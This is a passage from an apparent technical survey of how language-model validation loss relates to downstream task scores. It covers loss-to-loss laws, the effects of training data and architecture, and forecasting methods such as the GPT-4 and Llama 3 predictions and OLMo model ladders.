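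Qin and colleagues call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once the loss is known, nothing else about a run, such as its size or the number of passes over the data, would help predict the score. The plots support this only for models of up to 600 million parameters, and their scatter could hide small departures from it. Still, the result extends the equal-loss claim to repeated text and, more surprisingly, to paraphrases, which change what the model reads without adding new source documents.

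### Models with random shapes

Lourie and colleagues use the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" for a broader version of the claim, in which the architecture can vary too. They rely on it in their study of small-scale experiments because, if loss determines ability, a researcher can compare two model designs by their loss without predicting task scores.

The correspondence between loss and task performance appears in models of 4 million to about 270 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of educational web text. In one set of runs, the number of layers and attention heads, the learning rate, the batch size and other settings were chosen at random. For each task, models with equal loss had similar scores, whatever their size, training length or shape. The relationship between loss and score differed greatly between tasks, and on some tasks scores did not rise steadily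 as loss fell.

Lourie and colleagues report that models with the same loss have similar distributions of scores, not identical scores. This claim is more realistic, since two runs that differ only in their random starting values can score differently.

They also compared two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer within a steady range. One version normalises the input to each block of the network and the other normalises after the block's output has been added back in. The second was much harder to tune, but models of both kinds fell on the same trend on several tasks that small models can do, such as the easier part of ARC. At least for this change, a design that lowers the loss also improves the scores by the expected amount. (Larger changes of architecture can break the pattern.)

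Some of the overlap between curves in Lourie and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence for the equal-loss claim, because if every model is guessing, the curves overlap whether or not the claim is true. The six tasks include MMLU, on which Du and colleagues' models of up to 6 billion parameters were still near chance after as many as 250 billion tokens. Lourie and colleagues' largest models had about a twentieth as many parameters and trained on roughly 9 billion tokens.

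*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an earlier paper that Lourie co-wrote, accepts that models with equal loss tend to perform alike but calls the relationship "far from absolute". In particular, the relationship depends on keeping the training data fixed.

### Learning the same things in the same order

Xia and colleagues propose as an explanation that models of all sizes learn the same features of language in the same order, and that larger models get further. Loss would then measure how far a model has come in that sequence, so two models with equal loss would have learned roughly the same things and would do about equally well on any task that depends on them.

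Their evidence comes from individual tokens in the validation text. For each token, they checked whether a model's perplexity was still falling, had levelled off or was rising over the rest of its training:

- Tokens that had levelled off for the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also levelled off for the larger models. They were mostly prepositions, articles and other function words, and punctuation.
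- Tokens that had levelled off for the 175-billion-parameter model at the same point were still improving in smaller models.
- Some tokens became harder for the 1.3-billion-parameter model as training went on. Larger models went through the same worsening and then recovered.

These changes largely coincided across model sizes when plotted against validation perplexity. However, the three categories covered only about 60 percent of tokens, because the rest followed no clear trend.

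Du and colleagues' bilingual models provide indirect support. The average loss over both languages predicted English and Chinese scores equally well at every model size. If large models had learned Chinese earlier relative to English than small ones did, the curves of Chinese scores against loss would have differed by model size.

If models learn skills in the same order, that would also explain why models with equal loss perform alike whether they lack parameters or data. In the skill-frequency theory of power laws, either shortage leaves a model without the rarest skills, because a model with too few parameters has no room for them and a model with too little data has not seen enough examples of them.

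The order is not exactly the same for all models. Xia and colleagues generated text by favouring words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately" followed by a statement that the day was not very good. Larger models assigned these texts lower probability than smaller models did, the reverse of the usual pattern. The same reversal appeared in GPT-Neo, a separate family of models.

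During training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model first got better at predicting these texts, then worse, while the smallest model only got better. This partly fits the idea of a common sequence, with the smallest model stuck at an early stage. But perplexity on these texts followed validation perplexity less closely than perplexity on other generated texts did, and Xia and colleagues conclude that models with the same perplexity do not make exactly the same predictions.

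### How large a size effect could go unnoticed

The researchers judged mainly by eye whether the curves overlapped. Du and colleagues' correlations are less informative than they look because they pool checkpoints from models of different sizes. If scores improve strongly as loss falls, the correlation can be high even when models of different sizes score somewhat differently at equal loss.

Suppose accuracy rises linearly from 20 to 60 percent as loss falls from 2.4 to 1.8, and one of two models is 2.5 percentage points more accurate at every loss. If both models have checkpoints spread evenly over that range, the Pearson correlation between loss and accuracy across all the checkpoints is still −0.994, the same as the measured value for TriviaQA. In this example, a gain of 2.5 points normally requires lowering loss by about 0.04, which is slightly more than the calculated loss gap between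 Gopher and Chinchilla. Model size could therefore have a practically important effect on accuracy even when the correlation is nearly perfect.

The three long runs also overlap less in loss than the number of checkpoints suggests. By the refitted law, the 32-billion-parameter model would reach the final loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model after about 50 billion tokens, close to the larger model's first checkpoint. The real overlap was probably wider, because the law describes models whose learning rate has already come down. Even so, most direct comparisons must be between neighbouring sizes, and small differences between neighbours could add up over a large range of sizes. Successive checkpoints are also not independent, so anything unusual in one run would affect many points.

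Random error in the scores sets another limit. A test with n questions measures an accuracy near 50 percent with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For two models with independent errors, the difference would have to exceed about 1.3 percentage points on TriviaQA, and about 6 points on the 508 questions of CLUEWSC, to stand out from chance at the usual 95 percent level. (Models that answer the same questions tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers these thresholds somewhat.)

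Two other studies ran into this problem. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models, while the bits per byte of the correct answers changed more smoothly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven models trained on text altered in various ways. All seven beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0 percent, in line with their lower losses, but the model with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy. The paper treats task scores only as supporting evidence because they are too noisy at that scale to rank similar methods.

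A more sensitive test would fit one curve to all the checkpoints for a task and then estimate how far each model size lies above or below it, with an error range. This would put an upper limit on the effect of size, instead of relying on a judgement that the curves overlap.

The evidence is strongest for factual recall, reading comprehension and common sense, where results from several model families agree. For exam questions and mathematics problems scored by accuracy, it comes mainly from Du and colleagues' three long runs, because most of the other models were too weak to score above chance.

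## How the choice of text changes the link between loss and performance

In the experiments behind the equal-loss claim, models in each comparison learned from the same text, or at most from paraphrases of it. When the training text differs, models with equal loss can perform very differently. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained a Llama model with 417 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens from each of three collections. These were FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (general web pages) and an uncopyrighted version of the Pile. They measured each model's average loss on five validation sets and its loss on the correct answers of several tests:

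| Training text | Average validation loss | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The first two models have the same validation loss, but on MMLU answers the C4 model's loss is more than twice as high. It is not simply a worse model, since it does slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. (Loss on an answer also depends on whether the form of the question is familiar, so the MMLU gap may overstate the difference in knowledge.)

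The Pile model has the lowest average validation loss only because one of the five validation sets comes from the Pile. On the other four sets, its average loss is about 3.57, the highest of the three models.

### Why an average over mixed text can mislead

Suppose that all text is either prose or code. Model A, trained mostly on prose, has a loss of 2.4 on prose and 1.8 on code. Model B, trained on equal amounts of both, has a loss of 2.6 on prose and 1.2 on code. If a fraction w of the validation tokens is code, the average losses are

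A: 2.4 − 0.6w, and B: 2.6 − 1.4w.

When 10 percent of the test text is code, model A has a lower loss than model B, 2.34 against 2.46. When half is code, B has the lower loss, 1.90 against 2.10. At 25 percent, both have a loss of 2.25, but A would probably do better on questions about a story and B on programming problems.

Measuring each model on its own training mix would be even more misleading. If A's mix was 10 percent code, A's loss on it is 2.34, while B's loss on its own mix is 1.90. Part of that gap comes from the text, because code is more predictable than prose and A's loss would also fall, to 2.10, on B's mix.

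Average loss is much more informative when the models share a training mix. If prose loss and code loss then fall together along one curve, regardless of model size, the average determines both. The equal-loss claim therefore depends on loss on one kind of text predicting loss on another among models trained on the same mix. Researchers can measure this relationship.

### Loss-to-loss laws

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, measured this with 528 models, 88 for each of six collections. Four of the collections were mostly English text, one was mathematical (Proof Pile 2) and one was code (StarCoder). The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and used up to 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations, and each run completed its own learning-rate schedule. A shifted power law described the relation between two losses, L₀ and L₁:

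L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

E₀ and E₁ are the values that the two losses would approach with unlimited parameters and data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated them from separate scaling laws, which left only K and κ to fit. If κ is 1, L₁ falls at a constant rate as L₀ falls. If κ is above 1, a given reduction in L₀ brings a smaller reduction in L₁ as L₀ approaches E₀, and if κ is below 1, it brings a larger one.

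The same formula covers three kinds of prediction:

- Train-to-train prediction compares two models with the same N and D but different training collections, each measured on its own collection.
- Train-to-test prediction takes a single model and predicts its loss on other text, or on the correct answers of a task, from its loss on its training collection.
- Test-to-test prediction compares two models with the same N and D but different training collections, both measured on the same test.

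Train-to-train prediction uses the equation L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁, where L₀ and L₁ are the losses of models trained on two different datasets. The fitted values of κ were between 0.88 and 1.13, and those of K between 0.55 and 1.72. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, the fit gives K = 0.63, κ = 1.10, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁ = 0.85. If a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 2.97, the fit predicts a loss of 1.48 for a model of the same size trained on the same number of StarCoder tokens. Most of that difference is due to code being more predictable.

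The equal-loss claim depends on train-to-test prediction. The table below applies the published fits for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, lowering the training loss in two equal steps of 0.40:

| Task | κ | Task loss at training loss 3.17 | At 2.77 | At 2.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.08 | 3.25 | 2.85 | 2.47 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 0.53 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.36 | 5.07 | 4.39 | 3.44 |

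The HellaSwag loss falls about as fast as the training loss. The ARC-Easy loss falls by 0.68 in the first step and 0.95 in the second. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that tasks like ARC-Easy depend on rare parts of the training text, which models fit only when they are larger or have trained for longer. By contrast, κ is above 1 from English web text to code, so a model that is already good at English improves little on code as its English gets better.

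More scale cannot always make up for unsuitable training text. In the test-to-test fits, as scale increases, the HellaSwag loss approaches 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu would reach 2.48 at a training loss of about 2.37. The two limits are extrapolations, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues think errors in such limits are the most likely reason for their predictions to fail.

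### How far the predictions extend

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the laws beyond the fitted range by training a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, using about 20 times the compute of the largest fitted runs. The curves generally extended well to these models.

A more practical test asked how a large model would do on a new collection, given only eight small runs on it and some runs on FineWeb-Edu, including the large one. The average errors, as percentages of the measured task loss, were:

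| Task | From FineWeb-Edu training loss | From FineWeb-Edu task loss | From compute, new runs only | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8 | 23.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 11.5 |

Predictions from the training loss on FineWeb-Edu were usually slightly better than extrapolations from compute. Predicting one task loss from another was unreliable except on HellaSwag, because both losses were noisy.

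The laws help more when the goal is a full scaling law for the new collection. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used eight new runs to translate a scaling law from an existing collection. The translated law explained 98.6 to 99.1 percent of the variation in loss across all 88 runs, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted to the eight runs alone explained 45 to 97.5 percent.

If a train-to-train law implies that L₁ always falls when L₀ falls, whatever N and D are, then the same split of compute between N and D minimises both losses. For a given budget, the best model size, and so the best ratio of tokens to parameters, would be the same for English and for code.

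The six collections agree with this only under some formulas. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used Kaplan and colleagues' combined formula with an irreducible loss added, because a shifted power law turns one law of that form into another. This formula gives an exponent a for the best model size of 0.52 on FineWeb-Edu and 0.51 on StarCoder. Fitting the additive law to the same runs gave 0.50 and 0.45. At 0.45, ten times as much compute would raise the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about 26 percent, so whether code needs a different ratio at large budgets remains open.

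### Changing one factor at a time

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, from their own models and public ones, to test what else shifts the curve of task loss against validation loss. They compared models that differed in only one factor and checked whether the checkpoints fell on the same curve.

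| Factor | Variants | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of the Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000, in bits per byte | Small |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Small |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Almost none |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Almost none |
| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | Almost none |

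Llama and GPT are transformers. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens through attention. All the models were dense, so the result does not cover mixture-of-experts models.

Removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly, while the paraphrases that Qin and colleagues added to their training text did not shift it. Researchers therefore have to test even changes to the training text that look minor.

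Some public Llama models also did not fall on the curve in the tokenizer comparison. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models, unlike their own, used the same matrix for the embedding table and the last layer.

Architecture seems to matter more in some individual results than in the overall curves. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the 417-million-parameter Llama and a Mamba model of about the same size both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but on ARC-Easy answers Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. This 0.46 gap is almost as large as the one between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4. With the other two training collections, the architectures differed by only about 0.1 on ARC-Easy. Among slightly smaller models, Mamba did better when trained on FineWeb-Edu and Llama did better when trained on C4, so noise probably accounts for part of these gaps.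 "Small" in the table describes the general trend, and the effect on a particular task can be larger.

### Reversing a comparison by changing the validation text

Comparing models trained on different collections requires a common validation text, because their training losses are averages over different text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which finds predictable improvement on only 39 percent of 46 tasks, also shows how much the choice of validation text can matter. It compares models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, using both C4 and code in 100 programming languages as validation texts.

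| Test | At equal loss on C4 | At equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both groups score about the same | C4 models score higher |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation about a passage | RedPajama models score higher | C4 models score higher |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. Only the loss used to match them has changed.

The likely explanation is that RedPajama includes code from GitHub, whereas C4's filters removed every page with a curly bracket and so discarded most code. RedPajama models therefore predict code well for their general level of ability. When a RedPajama model and a C4 model have the same loss on code, the C4 model is better at English and so scores higher on both tests.

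The same effect can put models trained on C4 at a disadvantage when C4 is the validation text, because they reach a given loss on it with less general ability. If the validation text resembles one group's training text, that group looks worse in a comparison at equal loss, but better in a comparison at equal compute because its loss is lower.

### Choosing text and weighting tokens to match an ability

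One remedy is to measure loss on the task's correct answers. Across six collections of training text, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models with the same task loss had roughly the same error rate, while models with the same training loss did not. On some tasks, the match between task loss and error rate was less close at high losses. The training text seems to affect accuracy mainly through the task loss, at least for these models, which shared a tokenizer and had no post-training.

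In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of more than 50 open models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, many of them post-trained as assistants. Loss on the correct answers predicted these models' scores even less well than average loss over all tokens. The researchers attribute this to differences in pretraining data, which can change the probability a model assigns to an answer's exact form.

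Their alternative gives each validation token a weight:

S = −(1/M) × (w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ),

where M is the number of characters in the text. A small layer added to a 1.8-billion-parameter language model assigns the weights. The method alternates between fitting a curve from S to the test scores and adjusting the weights to reduce the curve's errors. Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on smaller models and then predicted the scores of larger ones. Converted to percentage points, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

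| Test | Average loss | Loss on correct answers | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 31 | 8 |
| C-Eval | 16 | 19 | 6 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 18 | 7 |

Weighting the tokens greatly improved predictions on every test here except HellaSwag, where the unweighted average was slightly better. For BBH, the largest weights fell on tokens that require reasoning, such as the colour of the ball someone holds after a series of swaps. But the weights were fitted to known scores, and most of the 550 validation examples came from the tests themselves, so accurate predictions do not prove that the weights isolate a general ability.

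Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, created new validation text instead. They grouped 16 tests into six areas, such as knowledge, mathematics and code, and used a language model to extract the concepts and reasoning patterns behind the questions. A search then found related web pages, a second model discarded irrelevant ones, and the first model rewrote the rest as varied explanations and worked problems. In each area, open models of different families and sizes fell on a single curve relating loss on this text to average score.

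In the knowledge area, the typical error was 2.6 points for the rewritten text, compared with 4.8 for the retrieved pages alone and 8.5 for the original questions with their answers filled in.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. At that point, the relation between ordinary validation loss and task scores jumped, but the relation for loss on the new validation text barely shifted. This stability is useful because developers often change the data mix late in pretraining.

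Sun and colleagues also compared three models that differed in architecture and training mix. They used Ge and colleagues' method to learn token weights on two of the models, but the weights did not work across all three. Ge and colleagues had reported good results on their own models with two data mixes, but they had included early checkpoints from both mixes when learning the weights. Token weights may therefore need refitting for each new mix. Sun and colleagues' text also has limits. It still starts from the tests whose scores it predicts, and their comparison of model families used loss per token instead of bits per byte.

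A different approach keeps the individual token losses instead of averaging them. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a model's later scores from its scores in the first fifth of training and its probabilities on 256,000 validation tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for curves fitted to predict scores from average loss, even though the curve predictions used the true future loss.

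Most of this gain came from the earlier scores. On the ten tests reported separately, the curves had an average error of 3.6 points, a network given only the earlier scores had 2.1, and adding the token probabilities reduced it to 1.8. Adding only average probabilities to the earlier scores made predictions worse on eight of the ten. Individual token losses contain useful information that the average loses, but they improve predictions only modestly. The fitted curves' error was about four times as large on model families with new training text and architectures as on new random seeds, which is further evidence that a curve from loss to score does not transfer well between model families.

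Better validation text may not make loss a good predictor of every ability. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports at most a slight correlation between pretraining loss and models' ability to use long documents. Measuring loss on long text did not solve the problem.

### Which comparisons of loss are valid

| Difference between the models | Does equal loss suggest equal task performance? |
|---|---|
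| Parameters and training tokens only | Yes, if both losses come from the same validation text |
| Tokenizer as well | Roughly, in bits per byte |
| Dense architecture as well | Roughly, with a check on the tasks that matter |
| Training text, with each model measured on its own text | No |
| Training text, with both models measured on a common text | Not in general, since it shows only that they predict that text equally well |
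| Training mix changed partway through a run | Only between checkpoints from the same stage |

A developer choosing between two training datasets can measure each model's loss on several validation texts, including some unlike either dataset. If the models' ranking changes with the text, average loss is not enough to choose between them. Loss on correct answers is a better guide when the models share an architecture and tokenizer, but the developer needs task scores to compare models from different families.

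## How a loss is turned into a predicted task score

A developer planning a large model can forecast its task scores from small models trained on the same text. Usually, the developer first fits a scaling law to the small models and uses it to predict the large model's loss. The developer then fits a second curve to the small models' losses and scores, and uses it to convert the predicted loss into a score. This second step relies on the equal-loss claim, because if large models scored differently from small ones at the same loss, a curve fitted to small models would mispredict a large model's score.

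### An exponential curve for average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, plotted the average error of their models on 17 tasks against validation loss on C4. The points followed the curve

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL),

where Err is the average share of wrong answers and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At a very high loss, the exponential vanishes and the error is ε. As the loss falls, the error drops further and further below ε. Perplexity (PP) is e^L, so the same law can also take the form

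Err = ε − k × PP^(−γ).

If γ is 1, halving the perplexity doubles the distance between the error and ε.

A simple case shows why a power of perplexity is a natural choice. Suppose an answer is ℓ tokens long and counts as correct only if the model gets every token right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of about 1/PP, it gets all of them right with probability PP^(−ℓ), and the error is 1 − PP^(−ℓ). This is the law above with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to ℓ. Real tasks don't match these assumptions exactly, so Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants to data.

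Under this law, each equal reduction in loss lowers the error by more than the one before. That cannot continue once a model answers nearly everything correctly, so the formula suits the range where scores are still rising.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* tests whether loss can predict task error by forecasting the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. A loss law fitted to five runs with at most 411 million parameters predicted the larger model's loss with a 0.7 percent error. Together, those runs used less than half a percent of the larger model's compute. Fitting the curve from loss to task error required one more run, with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to about a twentieth of the larger model's compute. For models trained on the RedPajama collection, the predicted average task error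 was within 0.05 percent of the measured one.

The 0.05 percent error for models trained on RedPajama was partly luck. The same procedure was off by 0.14 percent for models trained on C4 and by 2.94 percent for models trained on RefinedWeb. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the RedPajama error rises to 10.64 percent. This suggests that forecasting a score requires larger trial runs than forecasting a loss.

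### A sigmoid from task loss to accuracy

For a single multiple-choice task, forecasters more often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

L is now usually the task loss. The constant b is the score of a model that guesses, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how sharply the curve rises. The curve has to flatten at high loss, where weak models guess, and at low loss, where very strong models cannot score above 100 percent.

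In this example, the first step overestimates the loss by 0.03 bits per byte. The constants are invented, for a test with four options per question: b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.80 bits per byte.

| Predicted loss | Predicted score | True loss | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 26.3% | 1.17 | 26.8% |
| 1.00 | 33.9% | 0.97 | 36.6% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 0.77 | 68.1% |
| 0.60 | 91.1% | 0.57 | 93.2% |
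| 0.40 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 99.0% |

The same error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by half a point or less at the ends of the curve and by 5.6 points in the middle. The curve's steepest slope is a × k/4, which here is 1.9 points of accuracy for every 0.01 bits per byte.

Real tasks differ considerably in how steeply the score changes with loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2024) fits sigmoids to eight tasks. With the fitted constants, a loss error of 0.01 bits per byte at the steepest point of the curve changes the predicted score by 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA.

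A more extreme case came up when they tried a different loss on PIQA that also takes the wrong option into account. PIQA has two options per question, so a model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model with a loss of 0.65 already scores 83 percent. For their 13-billion-parameter target, a 0.6 percent error in this loss led to a 2.9 percent error in the score.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

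The best-known early forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI described the prediction as highly accurate but did not give a figure.

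OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast went straight from compute to score:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k).

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Because the formula averages logarithms, an improvement from 1 to 2 percent on one problem counts as much as one from 50 to 100 percent on another. Progress on hard problems is therefore visible while the pass rate is still very low. But the method requires a pass rate above zero for every model, so OpenAI used only problems that each model solved at least once in many attempts.

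OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The published plot shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Registering the predictions and reporting the miss make this stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data.

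### Llama 3 and the model ladder

Meta used the two-step method for its 405-billion-parameter model, as it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first related compute to the loss on correct answers, using compute-optimal models trained with at most 10²² operations. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, using both these models and its older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more compute.

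The target model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest small run. The forecast of its score on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, was only slightly too low. This is an impressive extrapolation, but Meta shows the result for only one test, and the Llama 2 models covered part of the range of compute in the second step. Those models were also trained on a different data mix with a different tokenizer, and either difference could have shifted the curve.

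Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the task scores of two larger OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took 3.2 percent of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 percent of that used for the 13-billion-parameter model.

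They first fitted the additive law to the ladder models' task losses, with separate constants for each task. They then fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs of loss and score from checkpoints throughout the runs. They smoothed the noisy values and added an artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score to keep the fit sensible on tasks that small models do badly. The average error of the final predictions was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

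The next table shows where the errors came from for the 7-billion-parameter target. Each figure is a percentage of the measured value.

| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in score, using the true loss | Error in score, using the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Social IQa, everyday social situations | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
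| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 1.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 |

The two steps' errors partly cancelled on PIQA and Social IQa and added up on ARC-Challenge, where the prediction was 10.4 points too low. On CommonsenseQA, a poor prediction of the loss added little error to the predicted score because the curve is shallow. HellaSwag has the steepest curve of the eight but also the most accurate loss prediction.

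Replacing task loss with validation loss on C4 cut the prediction error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9 to 1.4 percent. It also lowered the average error over the eight tasks, from 5.2 to 3.1 percent for the smaller target model and from 5.8 to 4.7 percent for the larger. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the default. Task loss gave better predictions on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have thousands of questions and are therefore the most reliable tests of a prediction method. They also doubt that C4 loss would work as well for tasks far from ordinary web text.

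A forecaster can get some warning of a bad prediction from how much a task's loss varies across the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten tasks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. Error also depended on the size of the ladder. Cutting the ladder's compute to 0.1 percent of the target's raised the MMLU error from 1.3 to about 12 percent, and adding larger models generally helped more than adding longer runs. When the researchers applied the same ladder to a 32-billion-parameter model with about 220 times the ladder's compute, the errors grew, but predictions for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

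All these forecasts use the cloze format, where the evaluator compares the probabilities of full answers. With lettered options, the ladder models score at chance, so their scores can't be used to fit a curve. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores with lettered options to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the smaller target model's training and the first quarter of the larger's. They also had to fit a separate curve from loss to score for each target.

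### Why averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Gadre and colleagues' forecasts were much worse for single tasks than for the average. The table gives errors as percentages of the measured error rate:

| Training text | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| C4 | 0.14 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 |
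| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 |

The average score across tasks is easier to forecast than the score on each task, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each have an independent error of about 4 points, the error of their average is about 4/√17, or 1 point. Averaging does not remove errors that the tasks share. If the first step predicts too high a loss, for example, the forecasts for all the tasks will be too pessimistic.

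Averaging also smooths the curve, because scores on different tasks rise steeply at different losses. While one score is rising quickly, others have barely started to rise or have levelled off, so the average rises more gently than a single task's score does in its steep stretch, and is less sensitive to an error in the loss.

The choice of tasks also helped prediction. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability that a model gives to wrong answers.

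An accurately predicted average score is useful for comparing two training recipes, but much less useful for judging whether a model will be able to do a particular task, because predictions for individual tasks can still be far off.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

Some researchers leave out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

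−ln Q = A / C^α

to twelve tests, where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula applies to models with the same number of tokens per parameter, in this case 20.

The formula has only two constants, but it still gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is 0.2 and Q starts at 5 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, so Q rises to 15, 30, 47, 62 and then 74 percent, with gains that grow at first and then shrink. Under this formula, the score approaches 100 percent as compute grows without limit. Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version with a lower ceiling for tests that contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

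The law was fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error over the twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points. As a share of the measured score, the error was 0.6 percent on the science questions of SciQ, 9.7 percent on GSM8K, and 13.4 percent on the programming test LBPP.

The direct law had an average relative error of 1.96 percent, compared with 6.35 percent for the two-step method with a sigmoid and 6.67 percent with a straight line. This comparison apparently covers only some of the twelve tests, because the direct law's average error over all twelve was 4.72 percent. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second step magnifying the errors of the first. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fitted the small runs better than one of the direct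 curves did but predicted the large runs worse.

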